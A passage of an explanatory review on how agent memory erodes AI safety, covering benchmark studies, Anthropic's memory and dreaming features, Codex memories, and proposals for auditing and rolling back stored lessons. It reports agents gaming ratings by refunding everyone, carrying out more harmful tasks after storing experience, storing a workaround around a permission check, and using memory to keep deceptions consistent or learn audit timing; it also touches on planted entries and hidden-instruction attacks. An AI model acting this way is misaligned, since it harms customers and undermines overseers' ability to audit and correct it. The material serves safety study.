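In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the control that the earlier experiments lacked. They also used memories that agents had built themselves, from harmless tasks only. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stored workflows with Agent Workflow Memory and then faced harmful tasks from three benchmarks. BrowserART contains requests for harmful actions in a web browser, such as creating a fake identity. The web tasks in Agent-SafetyBench cover risks such as leaking private data, and SafeAgentBench covers dangerous household actions. The agents carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, with increases of between 1.8 and 14 percentage points.

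The researchers controlled for context length in a test with ReasoningBank's live memory. In the control condition, they removed the memory entries and had GPT-4o expand the agent's ordinary instructions until the context was as long as before. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks the agent carried out.

| Model | BrowserART, no memory | With memory | Longer instructions | SafeAgentBench, no memory | With memory | Longer instructions |
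|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

BrowserART has only a hundred tasks, so Claude's five-point rise, taken alone, could be due to chance. Together, the results make it very unlikely that length alone caused the decline, but they don't show which feature of the entries did. The longer instructions kept their original safety requirements and didn't look like advice from past tasks. Irrelevant entries in the same format would have been a better control, especially since ReasoningBank's agents did about as well with irrelevant lessons as with real ones in the tests of faithful use.

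To find out why agents had become less safe, three annotators examined cases in which an agent acted safely without the memory and unsafely with it. Some stored steps, such as lighting a fire, were harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Others were generic routines for finding an object and using it. In one published prompt, a household agent's task is to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The agent's memory contains advice to locate an object before using it, which is sensible for a desk lamp but also helps with the dangerous task.

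In other cases, the memory had taught the agent the right output format. Without a memory, the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't produce a valid plan. Such cases made up 5% of GPT-4o's failures on BrowserART. On SafeAgentBench, they made up 26.5% of GPT-4o's failures and 38.9% of Claude's. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects a gain in competence. The harm is just as real, but warning the agent to distrust its memories would do little to prevent it, because the agent isn't misapplying them.

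Retrieving more entries made agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, storing some refusals too, by adding fifty harmful tasks to the agents' experience. When the memory kept only examples of carrying out these tasks, the agents became steadily less safe. When it included refusals, alone or alongside those examples, most of the decline disappeared, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Agents apparently overgeneralise from examples of refusing as much as from examples of acting.

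### Sudden and gradual drift

The refund agent's safety collapsed within ten rounds. When Shao and colleagues let models train on their own data, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. They conclude that drift through memory can be abrupt because a single incident can trigger it. Their account isn't entirely consistent, however, because they write in an appendix that the agent's preference for refunds developed gradually.

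Zhao and colleagues found a third pattern, in which agents became less safe early on and then mostly levelled off, without recovering. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, a small change for a test with 657 cases.

The difference probably depends on what the agent learns. If it compares the ratings of its actions, its behaviour can change as soon as a different action has the best record. If it learns general habits for completing tasks, most of the effect may come from the first few entries. The agents in the plateau experiment retrieved three entries at a time, so they saw no more advice in context with 800 entries in memory than with three. This would explain the plateau, though the researchers didn't test it. For a developer, the early rise means that a safety test on an empty memory is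 out of date almost immediately, and the refund collapse means that several good results in a row don't guarantee the next one.

### Results with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reused the forty-case design to test eleven models, again with ten cases per field and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Their report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, some of whose researchers had also worked on the original study. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices without and with the memory for four of the models, and the average for all eleven.

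| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Average of eleven models | 48 → 81 | 1 → 89 | 0 → 64 | 1 → 32 |

Newer models were not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4 made 23 unsafe choices and Sonnet 4.5 made none, and Gemini's total fell from 39 to 31, but GPT-5.2 made 25, compared with 14 for GPT-5. These comparisons are rough because the cases or the judging may have changed. Without memory, no model made an unsafe choice in the original study, but here ten of the eleven made them in 40% to 80% of the sales cases. Much of the problem in sales therefore came from the models or the test, not the memory. The service results show the effect of memory most clearly,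 since ten models went from almost no unsafe choices without it to unsafe choices in at least 90% of cases with it.

Despite Claude's perfect score, Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat less safe after storing experience from harmless tasks. Resisting a suspicious table of ratings seems to be easier than noticing that a useful routine now serves a harmful purpose. The newest of these models date from late 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same tests on the much stronger models released since.

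Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt-based remedy. It lowered the average rate of unsafe choices from 66% to 53%, but its effects were very uneven. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in service. In sales, two other models each made two more unsafe choices in ten cases with the remedy than without it.

Another experiment in their report suggests that experience can also make agents more resistant to attack. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running agents, which keep their core instructions in a file that they can edit. The researchers let such agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where many popular posts were about security. They then gave four models the file that one agent had edited and tried thirty attacks on each, using web pages with hidden instructions. Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120. The experiment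 tested only one edited file, but the result fits the idea that the direction of drift depends on what the agent reads and stores.

### TAME: drift that varies by subject

Agents can drift even without misleading ratings, but drift is less uniform than the refund experiment might suggest. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from ordinary tasks and told them truthfully whether each answer was right. They then froze the memories and tested the agents on safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, omitting some of these for code and tool use. The table shows the percentage of test items on which the agent behaved acceptably, with an empty memory and after all the tasks in each subject. TAME is also the name of the researchers' own system.

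| Model and memory | Mathematics | Science | Tool use | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 60.9 → 55.3 | 75.3 → 81.5 | 69.8 → 67.8 | 39.7 → 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 55.0 → 50.7 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 77.5 → 76.2 | 46.2 → 39.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, TAME | 58.2 → 56.9 | 82.3 → 81.6 | 81.2 → 79.5 | 52.2 → 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 68.3 → 66.7 | 71.4 → 78.2 | 66.4 → 60.4 | 78.7 → 80.0 |
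| GPT-5.2, ReasoningBank | 69.0 → 67.3 | 81.3 → 79.8 | 75.8 → 58.1 | 84.6 → 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2, TAME | 70.4 → 71.1 | 81.7 → 80.7 | 76.2 → 72.8 | 85.7 → 84.7 |

The paper's abstract reports an overall decline, but results varied by subject. In mathematics, scores fell with every existing memory system, though by less than two points with GPT-5.2. In science, they stayed about level with ReasoningBank and rose with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The largest drop was 17.7 points, for GPT-5.2 using ReasoningBank on tool use, so the newer model wasn't consistently steadier than Qwen3-32B.

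The instructions that come with a memory can affect behaviour more than its contents do. On the science tests, plain GPT-5.2 behaved acceptably on 60.7% of items, compared with 81.3% when it had ReasoningBank's instructions and an empty memory. That gain is larger than any loss in the table. A developer who compared only the plain agent with the experienced one would have concluded that experience had made the agent safer.

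TAME stores each lesson with a written warning about its possible risks, which the agent sees whenever it retrieves the lesson, instead of checking lessons and rejecting bad ones before storage. It also keeps an estimate Q of how useful the lesson has been, and updates it after each use:

Q' = Q + αc(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, c is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the lesson contributed, and α is 0.2. A new lesson starts at 0.5. If an agent learned to issue refunds and a high rating counted as success, the first well-rated refund would raise Q to at most 0.6, so a single lucky result would have less influence than it has on a raw success rate. But further high ratings could raise Q to 0.68 and then 0.74. The formula has no term for whether the refund was justified, so only the warning could discourage the agent from using the lesson.

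The evidence that the warnings help is weak. When Cheng and colleagues removed them from GPT-5.2's science memory, its final score stayed at 80.7%. When they also removed the estimates of each lesson's contribution, it fell to 80.2%, a difference of about five test items out of 946. A separate safety filter had a larger effect on Qwen3-32B with ReasoningBank, raising its final score on the code tests from 39.5% to 76.9%. But with the filter, the agent's accuracy on the tool-use tasks fell from 62.4% to 52.2%, below the 56.8% it achieved with no memory.

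## Claude's memory files and scheduled memory review

Most of the agents described so far existed only in research tests that ended after a few hundred tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic began offering a strategy memory commercially as part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that developers at other companies use to run agents on its Claude models. Each run of an agent, called a session, starts with a fresh context. The agents write their lessons into text files, and a scheduled process that Anthropic calls dreaming reviews past sessions and rewrites the files.

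### Files, versions and permissions

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent opens and edits the documents with its usual file tools, and a note in its instructions gives the folder's location and describes its contents. The agent decides which files to open, whereas in ReasoningBank a program chose the entries by comparing embeddings. This lets the agent look something up in the middle of a task, but it can also forget to look.

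By default, the agent can both read and write to a store, so the memory can change as the agent works. A developer can instead make the store read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes. Access is set per session, so agents that serve customers can have read-only access to a store that a supervised agent is still updating. A session can have up to eight stores, so a developer might keep company rules in a read-only store and let the agent write its own lessons in another.

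Every change to a file creates a version that records where the change came from. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and keeps the recent versions of an existing file for longer. To undo a change, the developer finds an earlier version and writes its text back into the file. This works one file at a time, so if the agent has copied a bad lesson into six files, the developer has to repair all six. If a file changes often and nobody notices a mistake for two months, the version from before the mistake may be gone unless the developer exported it.

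When a developer deletes a file, agents can no longer read it, but its versions remain until their 30-day retention period ends. The developer can also erase the text of an old version, such as one containing a password, while keeping the record of who changed what. Archiving a store makes it permanently read-only and stops new sessions from using it, while deleting the store destroys every file and version in it. A developer who suspects that a store has taught an agent something harmful should archive it rather than delete it, because an investigator will need the text.

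A store holds at most 10,000 files. Once it is full, the agent can't add more until someone removes old files or switches to a new store.

### How a dream rewrites the memory

Agents write notes in the middle of other work, so a store gradually fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A dream is a separate job that tidies the store. As Anthropic's *Dreams* explains, the developer specifies a store, the transcripts of up to a hundred past sessions, and the Claude model to do the work. The program copies the store, and the model reads the transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new lessons. A dream takes a few minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts.

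The original store doesn't change. The developer gets a second store, which has no effect until it is attached to new sessions. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can have memory updated automatically or review the changes first. With automatic updates, software presumably attaches the new store as soon as it is ready, before anyone has read it.

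A dream gives the developer a reorganised store without a list of edits, so the developer has to compare it with the old store to notice a lost exception, like the one in the train-booking playbook. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the old store after the switch, and archiving is safer. The dream also works from a copy, so it will probably miss any lessons that agents add to the original while it is running.

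Developers can steer a dream with general instructions, such as to focus on coding style or leave certain content unchanged. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so developers have to make those edits by hand.

Memory entered public beta on 23 April 2026, according to the Anthropic release note relayed in the AI Frontier Labs Release Notes Podcast's *Claude Platform on April 23, 2026* (2026). Dreaming followed on 6 May and is still a research preview. Its launch announcement is dated 19 May, but Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026), dated 12 May, already lists dreaming among the features introduced in San Francisco. Jangwook Kim's *Code with Claude 2026* dates the San Francisco conference to 6 May and the London one to 19 May, which may explain the later date on the announcement.

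### Four layers of memory

Anthropic tested memory and dreaming in *The components of agent memory* (2026), a study it published on 6 November. The study distinguishes four layers, which 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary, sets out much like this:

| Layer | Content | Use in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and results | The agent searches or rereads them |
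| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent chose to keep | The agent opens the relevant files |
| Wiki | Pages on different topics, with links between them | The agent follows the links |
| Injected context | A short text | The program loads it at the start |

Transcripts take up the most space, but a dream can use them to check whether a note is true. Injected context saves the agent a search, but any mistake in it reaches every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which acts as an index to its other memory files.

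The study used different models and tasks for different layers, so it can't tell us which layer is best overall.

### Database questions and unverified guesses

In one task, from Continual Learning Bench, the agent had to answer a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it saw the correct answer and could write a note. Each question started a new session, so only its notes carried over.

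Models differed greatly in what they wrote in their memory files, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The older Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files full of untested guesses about its mistakes. Opus 5 usually wrote down a rule and the evidence that it was right, along with warnings about traps in the database.

Before answering, Sonnet 4.6 also read its notes less than half of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and then test its guesses, its score almost doubled. The instruction addressed both habits at once, so it's unclear which had lowered the score more.

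Newer models needed less guidance. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited from memory when told only that the folder existed, and an instruction to record only failures removed most of the benefit. In 박's summary, memory raised average scores from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.564 to roughly 0.82 for Opus 5. The newest models gained less because they started from a higher score. The gains are large, but the agent saw the correct answer after every question, which deployed agents seldom do.

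### Pokémon Red: 413 files against ten

In the video game Pokémon Red, the player explores a map and earns badges by winning battles. Anthropic gave each model that played it a memory folder and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, item and character it met, and had earned one badge. Fable 5 had written ten files, nine of them in two folders, and had earned four badges.

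Most of Sonnet 3.7's notes described things that soon changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on the notes. It once started a fourth main folder and spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what the screen didn't show, such as its goals, routes and battle plans. Opus 5.5 kept similarly brief notes and finished the game. Lorica concludes that agents should store what is hard to rediscover, which seems right, but the badges don't show how much the tidier memory helped. Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won with worse notes. Giving Sonnet 3.7 the ten files would have been a better test.

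One of Fable 5's notes also shows how an agent can learn a superstition. After failing to catch a weak Pokémon seven times, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote that changing the timing after three failures leads to an immediate catch. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on luck, so the eighth attempt might have worked anyway.

In another run, one wrong note kept Claude from making further progress in the game. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system that it would enter from the west and leave in the east. It wrongly noted that a nearby building on the western side was on the eastern side. When it left the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, and recorded that as well. It then fell down a one-way slope that led back to an earlier part of the map. The navigation tool didn't show the slope, so Claude blamed the fall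 on walking too far west. It fell three times, considered giving up, and never reached the next city.

Anthropic then ran a dream on the folder with the wrong note. The model compared the notes with the transcripts and corrected the mistake. With the new notes, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a single example, but it shows that a dream can correct a false note that the agent kept relying on.

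The transcripts could show where the building was, but they often don't show whether a strategy is good. In the refund experiment, they would have confirmed that the customer gave a high rating, so a dream that checked the lesson against them would have found it accurate and might well have kept it.

### Company and legal documents

Anthropic also used dreams to build a wiki from about 350,000 files (420 million tokens) belonging to Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents wrote and corrected linked pages and checked them against the files. The wiki is mostly a memory for facts, but the process is the same as for a memory for strategies. Anthropic scored answers to 25 questions by the share of the grading criteria they met.

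| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

The wiki helped the agent search the original files but did not replace them. An eight-point gain on 25 questions equals two more fully correct answers, so it could be partly luck. The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Reading even a tenth of the files once would use 42 million tokens, as much as the wiki saves over 2,100 questions. The wiki therefore makes economic sense only for a collection that people consult often.

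With legal documents, the wiki's benefit depended on the question. One test had 24 questions about mergers, and more than half the questions required information from several files. The agent scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, where single files contained most of the answers, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, Claude wrote a 203-kilobyte wiki to summarise ten documents that totalled 115 kilobytes.

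### Customer reports and contrary evidence

Anthropic's customers report much bigger improvements than its own study found. Anthropic states in its dreaming announcement that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests at Harvey, a legal AI company, whose agents remembered how to get around problems with particular file types and tools. The Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, at 27% lower cost, in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Mahes, an Anthropic product manager, gives the reduction in errors as 90% in the talk *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*.

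The announcements don't include the number of tasks or the original success rates. A sixfold increase could take an agent from 15% to 90%, or from 1% to 6%. The companies may have improved their instructions or changed models at the same time. Their reports show that some businesses find the product useful, but don't establish how large the effect of memory is.

Some developers doubt that dreaming is worth the effort. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), a post on Hatchery's company blog, reports that agents do best on the main memory benchmarks when they can search their own raw logs, and that dreaming adds nothing for strong models. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.4 solved more puzzles with raw trajectories than with lessons. *Agentics* (theahura, 2026) is more sceptical. The author's company had built a product around session transcripts, but found that searching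 them didn't help agents with software tasks when the agents had other sources of context. Mining the transcripts automatically didn't help much either, unless a person took part.

There is better evidence that old notes need to be removed. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that could only add notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

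### One store for many agents

Several sessions can share a store, and whatever one agent writes becomes available to the others. Suppose two agents open the same list of delivery rules. One adds a rule about holidays and saves the file. The other, still working from the old text, adds a rule about islands and saves, which erases the holiday rule. To prevent this, a program can send its update with a hash, a short fingerprint of the text it originally read. If the stored text no longer matches the hash, the update fails and the program has to read the file again. This check is optional when a program edits a store.

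In a legal task in the November study, several agents overwrote each other's entries in a shared table of contract terms, although Anthropic advertises that agents can work in the same store without doing so. 机器之心 reports that the resulting brief contained only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. A hash check would probably have saved the lost entries but not improved the table's poor summaries. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms exactly. The next brief covered more of the facts, though it concerned the same contracts.

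Sharing also lets a bad lesson spread faster. In the refund experiment, one well-rated refund changed the behaviour of one agent. If that agent had written "refunds get high ratings" to a store shared by 500 sessions, all of them could have read it the same day. Dreaming might remove such a lesson or strengthen it. Anthropic promotes dreaming as a way to find workflows that many agents converge on, but agents running on the same model may also converge on the same mistake.

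A company can reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate store and making the shared store read-only. The agents then can't carry lessons from one customer to another on their own, so a person has to decide which lessons belong in the shared store. This slows learning, but that seems acceptable wherever agents handle money or private data.

### Who can see and change a lesson

Anthropic gives most of the controls in Managed Agents to the developer, who can read, edit and delete every file and trace which session wrote it. The session's log also includes the agent's reads and writes, so the developer can check whether the agent opened a particular file before it acted, but not whether the file influenced the action. The developer can switch a lesson off by editing or deleting the file, or by starting new sessions without the store. A store can't be removed from a running session.

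A business that buys an agent from such a developer gets only the controls that the developer passes on. It has more control if it runs the agents itself. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has let companies host agents and their session history on their own computers. The end user, such as a shopper asking for a refund, normally can't see the agent's memory or tell whether it has one.

People who use Claude's own apps have more control over what it remembers about them. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 25 August 2026 describe a settings page that lists everything Claude remembers and lets users edit or delete any item. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers and off for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans. It excludes topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them.

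### Codex memories

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps its memories on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it can carry over preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls from earlier conversations. The feature is off by default, and at launch OpenAI didn't offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

OpenAI advises teams to put binding rules in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that people write, and to treat memories only as a useful supplement. This is sensible because Codex writes the memories itself by summarising past sessions in the background, and a summary can leave out a rule.

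Codex has an optional feature, Chronicle, that also makes memories from what is on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes these memories as unencrypted text files that the user can read, edit or delete. The user can pause Chronicle and decide for each conversation whether Codex uses memories. Codex users therefore have much the same access to the files as developers have in Managed Agents, but anyone else who gets into the computer may be able to read them too.

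Codex also tracks how often it uses each memory. According to *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (2026), the agent that tidies the memories tends to keep the ones Codex uses often and gradually drop the rest. This helps keep the memory small, but frequent use is no better a sign of quality than ACE's helpful tags were. For example, a warning about deleting a customer's database may be worth keeping even if Codex rarely uses it.

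### What outsiders can't observe

Almost everything known about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Outsiders can't read the memories of deployed agents, so they can't measure how many lessons are false or how much agents drift. Anthropic's announcements don't include how many developers review dreams before using them. OpenAI has documented the local version of Codex fairly well, but Mem0, a company that makes memory software, notes in *how memory works in codex cli* that OpenAI hasn't published similar details about how the cloud version stores memories or how long it keeps them.

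Anthropic's announcements and documentation describe no incident in which a stored lesson harmed a customer. The failures in its study happened in a game and in benchmark tasks. The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because companies have little reason to publicise it and a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether it came from a stored lesson, the developer's instructions or the model itself. An investigator would need at least the session log and the version of the file that the agent read, and that version may disappear within a month if the developer has deleted the file.

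## Proposals to check, retire and undo stored lessons

Developers usually test a model's safety before they release it, when it has little or no memory. If an agent built on the model then writes lessons for a year, its customers deal with a combination of model and memory that nobody has tested. Several researchers have proposed ways to control such a combination but have tested only some of these methods.

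### The argument that memory changes alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals people intend. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent's alignment can change as it learns. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.) Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office tasks from written instructions but would be hard to employ. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give agents memory.

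Most of what an agent learns will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But some conclusions affect how it applies its values. For example, if an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people stores the conclusion that some animals or AI systems count as people, its values keep the same wording but now cover those animals or AI systems too. Developers can't easily block such conclusions, because the agent reaches and stores them in the same way as useful ones.

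Herd's evidence was mostly anecdotal. It included chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that ended in radical statements. Herd hadn't examined these cases closely, and suggested testing the idea with agents in simple text-based worlds. The refund experiments have since given better evidence that stored experience changes what agents do. They don't show that it changes their goals, since an agent that refunds everyone may just be following the record of what worked. Either way, safety tests done before release no longer describe the agent's behaviour.

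A reader called plex commented that most current alignment work would fail with future systems for this reason. Herd replied that the work is probably incomplete but remains useful, because a learning agent is still built on a language model. The evidence fits Herd's more moderate view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices when given the misleading ratings that swayed most other models, so training can limit what a memory does.

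More testing before release might not solve this problem. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that auditors could fill a test memory with as many entries as a real one, but couldn't easily reproduce the long history in which each entry influenced later ones. A model that rarely has a harmful aim might, on one of those occasions, write a note that makes later copies more likely to share it. Aims that involve influencing the future would be especially likely to spread this way.

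Redwood Research suggests keeping the memory readable, repeating audits after release, splitting the memory into separate stores and emptying them from time to time. A copy of the model without the memory could also monitor the agent, though it might miss a bad action because it lacks the context. Redwood acknowledges that the danger is speculative and that nobody has seen a clear example. The suggestions are still useful against ordinary drift, and emptying the memory restores the model the developer originally tested.

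### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, discusses records of particular events that an agent has taken part in. Agents can draw strategies from such records, but sometimes do so badly. For example, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's apartment. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot tries to fetch sugar the same way, because it doesn't understand that the owner had asked the neighbour's permission. The robot remembers the event accurately, but its strategy leaves out the permission that made the owner's action acceptable.

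DeChant also warns that memory could help an agent keep a deception consistent or learn when safety audits take place. On the other hand, a good record lets people monitor an agent and explain its actions. An agent's own history is also easier to withhold from it than public information, which it can find on the internet. DeChant proposes four principles:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
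- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- Memories should be in a format that users can separate from the rest of the system.
- Agents should not be able to edit their memories.

Written lessons do well on the first three, and TMEM's trained corrections do worse.

Almost every system described so far breaks the fourth principle, because the agent writes its own lessons. DeChant argues for the principle on the grounds that an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its performance could raise the reward by altering the record. DeChant admits some tension between making memories easy for users to change and making them impossible for agents to change. One way to reduce it is to prevent the agent from altering its transcripts but let it propose lessons, which would take effect only after a separate program or a person approved them.

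### Treating each new entry as a new version of the agent

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers published in October, set out what such an approval might involve. They describe an agent at step t as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ_t is the weights, M_t the memory, T_t the tools and skills, and W_t the workflows, including how agents pass work to one another. A new entry changes M_t, so the result, A_(t+1), is a different agent even if the weights are the same.

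After a task, the agent has a set of possible changes. Each change δ has a score û(δ) for how useful it seems and a condition c(δ), which is met if there is enough evidence that the change is safe and authorised. The program first rejects the changes that fail c, then ranks the rest by û. If it added c and û into a single score, a very useful change could rank highly even without permission.

The survey sets stricter requirements for turning a single event into a general rule. The system must have permission to use the lesson more broadly, and the lesson's original limits must still make sense where the rule will apply. The system must also keep any evidence against the rule and be able to trace the rule's source and anything derived from it.

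Suppose a shop allows refunds for faulty goods within 30 days of purchase. A customer's kettle arrives broken, the agent refunds it, and the customer gives the top rating. The agent proposes the entry "When a customer is upset, offer a refund at once." The entry has a high usefulness score but fails condition c, since the shop's policy doesn't allow refunds just because someone is upset. A search of past conversations also finds upset customers who only wanted to know where their parcel was. The agent then proposes a narrower entry: "When goods arrive broken within 30 days of purchase, offer a refund or a replacement."

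Before accepting an entry, the developer gives the agent the same test messages with and without it. Here, 100 messages come from customers entitled to a refund and 100 from customers who are not.

| Memory | Refunds to entitled customers | Refunds to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Without either entry | 88 | 2 |
| With the broad entry | 97 | 34 |
| With the narrow entry | 96 | 3 |

Among entitled customers alone, the broad entry comes out ahead by one refund, but it also causes 32 extra wrongful refunds. The narrow entry looks acceptable because its one extra wrongful refund could be chance. A small harm is still possible, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 5 percentage points. SoPivot's replay test is a simpler version of this comparison that checks only whether the agent's goal score falls.

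The program then records the change. Chen and colleagues write it as

(s, ℓ, σ) → (s′, ℓ′, σ′)

and attach to the arrow the operation and the condition that allowed it. The letter s stands for where the information is stored, ℓ for its safety attributes, such as its source and permitted use, and σ for the setting.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| s | Transcript of one conversation | Memory entry |
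| ℓ | One customer's case, with no authority over other cases | Covers broken goods within 30 days; may suggest a refund but not authorise payment |
| σ | The conversation about the kettle | All customer-service sessions |

The operation here is abstraction, and the condition includes the policy, the test results and the reviewer's approval. The record should also include the rejected broad entry and the version of the judge that scored the candidates. Otherwise an investigator couldn't tell whether later entries differ because the agent changed or because the judge did.

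Months later, a customer complains about a coffee machine that broke after 45 days. The program retrieves the refund entry because the two situations sound alike. The survey separates permission to store an entry from permission to act on it, so the program checks again, using the purchase date and the current policy. It might let the agent read the entry as background but block the refund. Chen and colleagues suggest several levels of influence, ranging from letting the agent see an entry, to letting it use the entry as advice for planning, to letting the entry authorise an action.

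Checking changes one at a time can still miss drift. If each of twenty entries raises the rate of wrongful refunds by one percentage point, the rate rises by twenty points even though no single test looks alarming. The survey therefore recommends repeating the tests after later updates and comparing the results with a recorded baseline.

An agent like ReasoningBank's writes up to three entries per task, so testing each entry with 200 messages would take up to 600 test conversations for every real task. To reduce the testing, a developer could test each day's entries together and examine them separately only if the results get worse, or test only entries about sensitive matters such as money and private data.

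### Why deleting an entry may not undo it

Suppose the shop starts replacing broken goods instead of refunding them, so the developer deletes the refund entry. By then, the agent may have merged the lesson with advice on apologising, written a script that fills in the refund form, and sent a summary to another agent. All three can preserve the old policy without containing the original sentence.

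Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and stores the workaround as a skill. The skill remains even if someone removes the material it came from. If a developer later trains a model on the agent's work, the model may learn the same workaround.

Chen and colleagues recommend isolating a suspect entry and recording what was derived from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the derived entries. The developer then repairs or deletes each of them. In the refund case, the program should rebuild the merged entry from only the advice on apologising, which is possible only if it kept that advice separately. Finally, the developer sends the agent messages about broken kettles to see whether it still offers refunds. The survey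 also says that a user who disputes an entry should be able to see where it came from and have its use suspended during the review.

The hard part is deciding what counts as derived. A model can use an entry in its context without mentioning it, so a list of the sources it names will miss some. Counting every entry in the context avoids this, but if the agent reads eight entries before writing each new one, most of the memory will soon appear to depend on most of the rest. The refund entry also led to refunds. Their high ratings may have become evidence for other lessons, and changing the memory cannot recover the money the shop paid.

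For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say that a claim of successful rollback should cover only the derived items that someone found and tested. A developer who can't trace the derived items could restore a copy of the whole memory from before the bad entry. This is more reliable, as long as nothing has spread to other systems, but the agent loses every good lesson it has learned since the copy was made.

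Outsiders can also plant entries, for instance by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. Recording where each entry came from therefore helps against attacks as well as mistakes.

### Retiring lessons that have gone out of date

A lesson can be correct when the agent stores it and become harmful later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a memory keeps such lessons. The main test used 50 random streams of 160 tasks. In each stream, the tool that worked for a given kind of task changed without warning. The table shows success after the change, along with results from two other tests by the same researchers.

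| Memory | Tools changed | User preferences changed | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.837 | not reported |
| Keep every entry | 0.210 | 0.138 | 0.583 |
| Retire contradicted entries | 0.950 | 0.872 | 0.890 |

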